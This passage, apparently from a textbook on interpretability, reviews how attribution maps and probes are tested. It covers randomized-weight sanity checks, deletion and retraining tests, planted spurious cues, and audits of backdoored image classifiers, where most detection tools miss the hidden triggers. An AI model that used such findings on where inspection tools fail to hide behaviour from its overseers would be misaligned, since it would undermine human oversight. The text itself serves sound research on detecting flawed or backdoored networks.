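The BERT study compared neurons with random directions. Researchers can make a more drastic comparison by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. The resulting network has learned nothing about dogs or grammar. If a tool gives much the same explanation for both networks, the explanation doesn't show what the trained network learned, however sensible it looks.

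### Randomizing an image network

Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In cascading randomization, they gave random weights to the layer nearest the output, then to the layer below it as well, and so on until every layer was random. After each step, they made a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. On Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, this took 17 steps. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to see which layers a map depended on.

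In label randomization, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a handwritten 3 might be labeled 7. They continued until the networks gave the shuffled label for over 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how the images relate to those labels.

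The researchers compared maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one that kept the plus and minus signs and one that ignored them. The other two, from image processing, were the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. The table summarizes what happened to six kinds of map when the researchers randomized the weights.

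| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the class score changes as the pixel changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | How strongly the last convolutional layer supports the class at that place | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each relu on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Almost none |
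| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, outlines remain |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient on the way from a reference image to the photograph, times the difference between the two | Signs change, outlines remain |

In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and guided backpropagation produced a detailed map of the bones. After the researchers replaced every weight with a random number, the network could no longer estimate age, but guided backpropagation produced a virtually indistinguishable map.

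When the network was trained on shuffled labels, gradient maps again changed a lot. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also kept the digit's outline, so someone who looked only at the maps could easily have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

### Why random weights can draw outlines

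Some of these methods behave like edge detectors, simple programs that trace the outlines in an image without using a network. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with one convolutional layer, followed by a relu at each position and a sum over all positions. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the windows covering it are active.

A single row of pixels, dark (value 1) on the left and bright (value 5) on the right, shows the effect. A window three pixels wide slides along the row with the arbitrary weights 1, 1 and −1.5. Its total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 in the dark area and 2.5 in the bright area. These windows are all active, so each pixel covered only by them has a gradient of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The two windows that straddle the edge have totals of −5.5 and −1.5, so the relu switches them off. Without their contributions, the four pixels around the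 edge have gradients of −0.5, −1.5, 1 and 2. The map is flat except at the edge, even though the weights are untrained. Other random weights would usually give different numbers in the same place.

Gradient × input copies outlines from the image more directly, because a black pixel has the value zero and so scores zero whatever the weights are. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 1, 5 and 10. A trained network with gradients of 0.5, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7 gives them scores of 0, 0.8, −3 and 7. A random network with gradients of −0.3, −0.9, 0.5 and −0.6 gives scores of 0, −0.9, 2.5 and −6. If the signs are ignored, both maps rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, but it falls to −1 when the signs are kept. Over many random networks, the signed correlation would average about zero, while the unsigned one would stay high.

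The choice of similarity measure can decide whether a method passes. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that their method passes cascading randomization when the comparison includes the signs of the scores. That defense is fair for maps that show positive and negative scores in different colors, but it doesn't help readers of the many published maps that show only the size of the scores.

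The outlines in integrated gradients also depend on the reference image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common choices, including all zeros and a blurred copy of the image. Whatever the network has learned, black areas score zero when the reference is all zeros, while smooth areas score close to zero and fine detail stands out when it is a blurred copy.

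### When a faithful map should stay the same

In a photograph of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing worth highlighting. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a correct map of either would then show the digit. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argue that some methods failed the comparison with random networks for this reason. The task determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on, so the task can hide how training changes the map.

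To remove this confounding, they average over several tasks. Write *S*(*x*; *M*) for the map that a method produces for image *x* and network *M*. The effect of training is then

Σ [*S*(*x*; *M*ₜ) − *S*(*x*; *M*′)]·P(*t* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the tasks *t*, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, *M*′ is a random network, and P(*t* | *x*) is the probability of the task given the image. If the method is insensitive to the network, the difference should be zero for every task, including artificial ones.

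Yona and Greenfeld therefore invented tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name whichever object belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random network. In another task, they added rectangles and circles to images of digits. The maps highlighted the shape if the network had learned to name shapes and the digit if it had learned to name digits.

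Guided backpropagation therefore depends at least partly on the network. But the evidence consists of example maps without a measured success rate, and a user still can't tell from the X-ray map whether the network learned anything about bones. Results can also change with the type of data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the same methods can perform very differently when the model and task change.

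Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the order of randomization. Cascading randomization starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. In one of their examples, the maps for a partly randomized network still marked a fish's outline and left the water blank.

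Large activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose a layer has two groups of equally many activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. Random weights with an average of zero now add up each group's contribution to a unit above. When the large group's contribution is positive, the chance that the small group contributes at least as much is

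1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

With a factor of three instead of ten, it is about 0.10, so the regions with the largest activations will probably dominate the map both before and after.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, many class scores remained similar because most of the signal bypassed the layer. A faithful map should then also remain similar.

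These arguments explain why a good method may look bad partway through the cascade. They are much weaker when a method fails at the end, where no learned layer remains, as in the X-ray example. Several of the researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in the test, but anyone can check the argument about the lower layers without relying on their experiments.

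### Static passes the test

Binder and colleagues also show that a worthless method can get the best score. Suppose a program ignores the network and fills every map with fresh random static. The maps before and after randomization will be unrelated, which is what the test rewards. In SSIM, the part that matters here is

(2σ_AB + *C*)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, two maps with a covariance of 0.8 get a score of 0.80, and two patches of unrelated static get 0.005.

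Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result under randomization may come from noise. Binder and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation beat gradient maps in a test that covers up parts of the image, although both do worse under randomization. They conclude that researchers should use randomization only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes.

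The same worry applies to a method designed to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) removes a pixel from one label's map if it counts more strongly towards another label. With this change, gradient × input no longer showed the outline of a 3 for a network trained on shuffled labels. But in a network with random weights, the label a pixel counts most towards is largely a matter of chance, so the method would remove pixels largely at random. That would improve the test result even if the trained network's map were no more faithful than before.

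*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce noise before comparing maps. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network at once rather than layer by layer, and measures how much more complex, or disorderly, the map becomes instead of comparing maps directly.

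Under Efficient MPRT, a program that always draws static should fail, because its maps are equally disorderly before and after the network is randomized. An edge detector should fail too, because its map doesn't change. But the test assumes that a faithful map of a random network is more complex than one of a trained network. If a method returned a nearly blank map for a random network, which could be a sensible answer, the complexity would fall and the method would score badly. Hedström and colleagues report that both versions made the results more reliable, but they still measure only how sensitive the maps are to randomizing the network.

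### A dead salmon in a language model

Explanations other than attribution maps can also appear for a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after the dead fish whose brain seemed, in a scan, to respond to human emotions, and it runs a similar test on a language network. The researchers gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the directions in which these averages varied most. Several directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05.

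They deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. Among 200 unrelated directions, about ten would pass this threshold by chance, and a standard correction would probably remove them. Their other result is harder to dismiss. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations, to identify the sentiment of each review. It did better than guessing on sentences held out from training.

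The probe probably succeeded because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different activations, and some of that difference survives the averaging. The probe can then learn from the labels which activations go with good reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the result would change with another sample or random start, or comes from running many comparisons without correcting for them.
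- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, for example because no weighted sum of activations captures how it represents sentiment.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researcher measures whether a probe can read sentiment from the activations, but claims that the network computes sentiment.

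The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. More data and proper corrections reduce the estimation error, and comparing with random networks exposes much of the mismatch, but none of these steps removes non-identifiability.

### Testing against many random networks

A single random network might do unusually well or badly, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using many. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random ones, and gives each explanation a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. If *k* random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

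*p* = (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*)

Suppose 4 of 99 random networks reach the trained network's score. Then *p* = (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05, where the added 1 counts the trained network. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it would have a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

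The researchers tried this with 100 random networks on each of three probing tasks. For sentiment, they used 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the pretrained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The gap between BERT and the random networks grew towards the later layers, so BERT may well represent sentiment in a way this small experiment could not detect. Still, accuracy well above guessing was not evidence that it does.

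For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, since knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech. The test measures what training added beyond what a probe could already read from the input.

The last task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language network called Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the network, and randomized the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end, the gap was about 25 standard deviations, but only because the random networks differed very little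 from one another. Most of what a probe could read about geography was already in the embeddings.

This use of the test can run into the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. BERT has twelve layers, and if a researcher tests each at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, if the results were independent. Dividing the threshold by twelve corrects for this, but the smallest *p* possible with 100 random networks is about 0.0099, which is above the corrected threshold of about 0.0042. A researcher would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

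### Three explanations with the same score

A small *p* means that random networks rarely score as well, but other explanations could score just as well on the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a network that has one input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy *X*. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals *X*.

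A researcher looks for the circuit that produces this behavior by setting all units outside a proposed circuit to zero. Units A and B are exact copies, so either one still gives the right output when the other is set to zero. The explanations "A produces the behavior", "B produces it" and "A and B produce it together" therefore all get a perfect score. If few random networks score perfectly, all three explanations get the same small *p*. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the third explanation, but no preference for simplicity can decide between two identical units.

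Setting one unit to 1 while the input is 0 separates the explanations:

| Circuit | Output on ordinary inputs | Output if *X* = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output if *X* = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | *X* | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | *X* | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | *X* | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | *X* | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the full network in every column. In this example the researcher knows which units to change, but in a large network two routes may replace each other only for certain inputs, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal this. Until someone finds one, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, not just the one the method returned.

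### Choosing what to randomize

A network with random weights has the same architecture as the trained network and receives the same inputs. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a randomly initialized network learned to remove noise from an image after training on that image alone, which suggests that the architecture contributes a good deal. An explanation that looks the same without training may therefore be right about the architecture and wrong only as an account of what the network learned.

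Each baseline keeps some things and removes others, so the one a researcher needs depends on the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests most of the baselines in this table.

| Baseline | What it keeps | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights everywhere | Architecture and inputs | Training produced the result |
| Learned embeddings, random later layers | Information in the embeddings | The later layers added something |
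| One random layer | All other layers | The result depends on that layer |
| Training on shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and the ability to memorize | The result reflects how inputs relate to labels |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All the information in the layer | Its individual units are special |
| An early stage of training | What the network had learned by then | The result appeared later in training |

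Visualizing features in a copy of the network with random weights could show which fine patterns come from the strides and pooling layers. That copy would be a poor baseline for testing whether a single unit is the natural thing to visualize, because the trained network could do better just from what the whole layer had learned. It would be better to compare single units with random directions in the same trained layer. Random baselines also matter for sparse autoencoders, which can find apparently interpretable features in networks with random weights.

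Researchers can also leave the weights alone and scramble the data. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Explain't* while studying how language networks represent the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. Many such networks use attention, which adds different amounts of information from the other words to each word's representation. Researchers often draw these amounts as lines between words, and read a thick line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as a sign that the network has related the two.

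Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the words' embeddings, added noise to the attention scores, or swapped positions, and found that the drawings still looked linguistically structured. A network that often attends to the previous word, for example, would produce orderly lines for almost any input. The result is closer to an informed impression than a test, because they report no measurements and nobody rated the drawings without knowing which inputs had been scrambled.

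They also found that by the middle layers, the activations at a word's position no longer closely resembled the word's original embedding. A line between two positions in those layers may therefore not represent a relation between the two words. This is a good reason for caution, but a change in the activations doesn't prove that the word's identity has been lost, because a rotation could change every number and still let a probe recover the word.

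In their other experiment, they used words' BERT embeddings to predict properties that people associate with the words, then repeated this after shuffling the properties. The best possible scores come from predicting each set of properties from itself. The scores in the first two rows combine precision and recall, and those in the last row are rank correlations.

| Word list | Real properties | Best possible | Shuffled properties | Best possible when shuffled |
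|---|---|---|---|---|
| 541 words, 2,526 properties | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4,436 words, 3,981 properties | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 535 words, 62 ratings | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The shuffled properties scored less than half as high as the real ones in every row of the table, although Abdelhalim and colleagues write that these scored nearly as high. The shuffled scores show that part of the original score came from the structure of the lists, such as how rarely each property occurs. That structure doesn't explain the large remaining difference, which may well reflect what the words mean.

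In a further test, they replaced each word's correct category with a random one, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal. On the shortest list of properties they report for this test, which has 541 words, the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But categories are only some of the 2,526 properties, and the rest were still correct, so the overall score could not have fallen far. Scoring the categories separately would show whether the embeddings predict the real ones better than the random ones.

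## Does the explanation point to what the output depends on?

An attribution map that changes completely when researchers randomize the network's weights can still highlight the wrong parts of a photograph. Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To find out which maps are right, researchers remove the parts of the input that a map highlights and see whether the output changes, or they build a known cause into a network and see whether a tool finds it.

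### Deleting what a map marks

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks a photograph's pixels by their scores on the map. A program then replaces the pixels with a fill, such as black, one at a time from the highest score to the lowest, and records the network's class score after each step. The deletion curve plots the class score against the number of pixels replaced. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the class score drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area under the curve.

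Suppose a network looks at only three regions of a photograph and computes its "dog" score as

4 + 4·ear + 2·fur − 4·nose

where each word stands for the brightness of that region, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A dog with a white ear (1), grey fur (0.5) and a black nose (0) scores 4 + 4 + 1 − 0 = 9. Map P ranks the ear first, then the fur, then the nose. Map Q has the opposite order. If the fill is black, deleting in P's order gives scores of 5, 4 and 4. Counting each step as a bar one unit wide, the area is 13. Q's order gives 9, 8 and 4, an area of 21, so P wins. P also wins the insertion test, by 26 to 18.

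But the nose has as large a weight as the ear. Q lost because painting a black nose black changes nothing. With white as the fill, Q wins:

| Fill | Map | Scores after each deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | P (ear first) | 5, 4, 4 | 13 |
| Black | Q (nose first) | 9, 8, 4 | 21 |
| White | P (ear first) | 9, 10, 6 | 25 |
| White | Q (nose first) | 5, 6, 6 | 17 |

Neither result is a mistake, because each fill measures how the photograph differs from a different image, one all black and the other all white. A researcher who uses only one fill may not notice that this choice can decide the winner.

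### Training the network again

Filling in pixels also makes an image unnatural. The score may then drop because the network has never seen such images, even if the deleted pixels contained nothing useful. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged images were unfamiliar.

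Hooker and colleagues developed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher makes a map for every training and test photograph, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average color, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered photographs. Hooker's team removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

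On all three photograph collections that Hooker and colleagues used, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a photograph, didn't help. Squaring the scores before averaging them did help, and this version easily beat random choice. The researchers could not fully explain why, since squaring without averaging brought only a small improvement.

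A serious limitation of ROAR is that the new networks don't have to use the same information as the original. Suppose a network recognizes cows by the grass, and a map correctly marks the grass. After the researcher removes the grass, a new network can learn to recognize the cows themselves and do just as well, so the correct map gets a bad result. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information is gone. ROAR is better evidence about where photographs contain information than about which information the original network used.

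ROAR also favors smooth maps. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so when ROAR removes scattered pixels, the new network can often infer them from the pixels around them. This is harder when ROAR removes a whole patch. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing the maps from its own method improved their ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM. The smoothing added no information about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a variant called ROAD. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD was introduced after criticism of ROAR's fixed fill.

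This bias can't fully explain why gradient maps did worse than random choice, since random pixels are scattered too. Another possible reason is that the positions of the filled pixels contain information. If a map marks a bird's outline, those pixels still form the shape of a bird, and a new network can learn to recognize it.

### Is there a neutral fill?

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the fill that replaces removed pixels, without retraining the network. They ran deletion and insertion tests on more than 20,000 explanations with 11 fills, including black, average colors, random noise and shuffled pixels. In the deletion test on a ResNet-50, the ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the fill.

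The insertion test gave much more stable rankings, but apparently because of a flaw in how it scores maps. It starts with nothing but fill, so maps score well if they quickly make the image recognizable again, whatever the fill. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by comparing the network's activations for an image with those for the most similar training image. On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were less stable too.

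Some methods also have an advantage with a particular fill. For a network that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, Picard and colleagues prove that gradient × input and integrated gradients give the best possible deletion result when the fill is black. Both methods rank pixels by how much the score would fall if each turned black, which is what the test measures. They also claim that plain gradients are best if the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, but that proof seems to have a sign error. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and if the test follows the plain-gradient ranking, it brightens the pixels with the largest weights first, which gives the worst deletion result. Their main point still holds, because the best order does depend on the fill.

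A good fill removes information without making the image unfamiliar. None of the standard fills did both, and those that removed more information made images more unfamiliar. For several fills, the network confidently predicted a class from an image that contained only the fill.

An image generator can fill a hole more naturally, but it may put back what the test was supposed to remove. Suppose a network recognizes a husky by the snow behind it, and the map correctly marks the snow. When the test removes that snow, the generator fills the hole with more snow to match the rest of the image, so the score hardly changes.

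Picard and colleagues therefore propose using feature visualization to make a separate fill for each network. They use MACO to find the image that brings every activation in the layer just before the output as close to zero as possible, rather than to maximize a unit. Such an image gives the network's last layer no evidence for any class. In their tests, this fill balanced removing information and staying familiar better than the existing fills did.

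This is a clever use of feature visualization, but it brings that technique's problems into the test. The researchers acknowledge that the optimizer may not find the best image. A bigger problem is that a deletion test pastes pieces of the image into a photograph, and an image that produces no activation as a whole may well produce some when half of it surrounds a dog's head. Their measure of familiarity also favors this fill, because an image with activations near zero can't be far from a training image with small activations. Until someone finds a neutral fill, a ranking of two explanation methods means little unless it holds for several fills.

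### What a total leaves out

Many attribution methods are complete, which means that a map's scores add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for a reference image. This limits what the scores can show. Suppose two networks each have a single input, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the first network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. A complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases, even though a small increase just before the input reaches 1 raises the first network's output and lowers the second's.

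Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that are both complete and linear (the map for the sum of two networks is the sum of their maps). If the class of possible networks is rich enough, any score for a feature is compatible with any behavior near the actual input. So someone who has only the score can do no better than guess whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. A deletion test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it also compares the photograph with a fill that may be far from it.

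The theorem doesn't cover every attribution method. A plain gradient, for example, isn't complete, and it shows the effect of a very small change, though not of a large one. Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order). Suppose training can produce two equally accurate networks, one that relies on grass and one that relies on cows. A faithful ranking must put grass first for one network and cows first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unordered. This is a good reason not to treat one network's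 ranking as a fact about cows, but a researcher who wants to explain that network doesn't need the ranking to be stable across networks.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Attribution maps have exposed real mistakes. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading the reactions of the people around him. Heat maps for an image classifier that was good at recognizing horses highlighted a source tag in the corner of some photographs. Many of the horse photographs in the dataset had this tag.

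The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse. The edits are much stronger evidence than the map because they show directly that the output depends on the tag. But without the map, the researchers might never have thought to try them. The classifier was an older type of model than today's deep networks, but a deep network could learn the same shortcut.

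This case was easy because the tag was visible, took up a small area, and appeared in photographs that the researchers examined. Anyone could also see that it had nothing to do with horses.

### Planting a cue in the training data

One famous success doesn't show how often the maps miss such a cue, because nobody knows how many cues an ordinary network has learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. In one experiment, networks learned to estimate age from hand X-rays, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. In others, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

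To check that the networks had learned the cue, they added it to images that each network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class. For the ordinary networks used for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

When the images contained the tag, the maps usually marked it. But they often marked it for networks that ignored it, too. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using SSIM, the measure of image similarity in which identical images score 1. These are the averages for a task with photographs of dog breeds:

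| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The gradient maps looked slightly more like the ideal map when the network ignored the tag. The difference was clearer with hand X-rays, for example SSIM scores of 0.67 against 0.46 for integrated gradients. Areas that are blank in both maps may raise all these scores, so a careful viewer might see a larger difference than SSIM measures. Still, a highlighted tag is not enough to conclude that a network uses it, which is why the edits in the horse case mattered.

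The maps did worse on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. This is probably a limit of heat maps in general, because a map can mark the background but can't show whether the network responds to the blur or to what is in the background.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the cue, as a user who didn't know about the tag might. They conclude that the maps did not reliably reveal the problem. In the tag experiments, maps from the two networks differed considerably for three of the four methods, with similarity scores of only 0.32 to 0.42. But these scores are hard to interpret because maps from two ordinary networks might differ just as much, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

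Their study with 200 people is easier to interpret. Participants saw the predictions of a dog-breed classifier, with or without an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. Half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad maps, the study tested lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user chooses. These are the median ratings for the network that relied on a cue:

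| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less enthusiastic about the network than people who saw none, but their median rating was a neutral 3. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the network. Users can test a suspicion precisely with TCAV, but they must already have one.

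*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task, and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective even when the user doesn't know the cue. The disagreement partly depends on what counts as detection. A program may find a statistical difference between the explanations for a faulty network and those for a sound one, but a person who has only the faulty network and doesn't know what to look for can't make that comparison.

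### Looking for the odd network out

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) designed a test around comparing ordinary networks with each other, which Adebayo and colleagues had not done. Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and collected 24 anomalous networks whose training differed in some important way. For each photograph, they calculated an anomaly score by dividing the average distance between the anomalous network's visualization and those of the 12 ordinary networks by the average distance among the ordinary networks' visualizations. For example, distances of 0.45 and 0.30 give a score of 1.5. A method detected an anomalous network if that network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every ordinary network.

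They tested four attribution methods and caricatures, which are synthetic images optimized to reproduce a layer's response to a photograph. The table gives their detection rates as numbers of networks.

| Anomaly | Networks | Guided backprop. | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, stylized or adversarial training images | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
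| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faces blurred in training images | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give a wrong answer whenever a trigger, such as a few altered pixels, appears in the image. The methods found nearly all the networks in the top row, but most of those networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs, so a simple accuracy test would have found them too. The methods did much worse on anomalies that accuracy tests are likely to miss.

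The individual counts can vary widely with the image-comparison program the researchers used to measure distance. Guided backpropagation found 4 of the 6 backdoors with one program, 1 with another and 5 with a third. No method did well on the subtle anomalies overall with any of the three programs.

A faithful visualization can still miss an abnormal network. The 50 photographs contained no triggers, and a backdoored network may process them normally, in which case a faithful map should look normal too. So Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly scores were higher for 40 images on which a network behaved abnormally than for 40 normal ones. They report the probability that a random abnormal image has a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

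When the images contained triggers, integrated gradients reached 94% to 99% on the six backdoored networks, although it had detected only one of them from ordinary photographs. The other attribution methods did equally well. As with the hospital tag, the maps can reveal a cue only if someone shows the network an image that contains it.

The results for missing classes are stronger evidence against the methods. A network trained without photographs of backpacks misclassifies every one, so its behavior on these images is clearly different. Yet only 2 of the 33 results were above 70%.

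Integrated gradients reached 77% to 85% for networks trained with class numbers printed on between a tenth and half of the images, but only 42% when all the training images had a number. This is surprising, because the strongest cue should be the easiest to find. A likely explanation is that images without a number were just as unusual for a network trained only on numbered images, so the "normal" images also got high anomaly scores.

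Denain and Steinhardt call their tests easy, because real networks differ in more than their random starting points and because half of the backdoors they tested affected 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it. In practice, a user may also have no ordinary networks to compare against.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

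If no available photograph contains the trigger, attribution maps and real examples can't reveal it. An optimizer might, since it can produce images that are not in any dataset. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using a ResNet-50 with 12 backdoors of three kinds. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, pasted into a photograph. Others were styles, such as a wood-grain texture over the whole image. The rest were ordinary objects. For example, the network tended to label photographs containing a fork as cicadas.

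The researchers first tested 16 attribution tools on an easier task, marking a patch in photographs that already contained one. Most did little or no better than an edge detector. Denain and Steinhardt describe the same results more favorably, noting that most tools located the patch approximately.

They then used nine synthesis methods to make images without access to the triggers. Each method had its own group of 100 participants, who saw ten of its images for each backdoor and chose the trigger from a list of eight. Another group saw the images from all nine methods. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did clearly better than that, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

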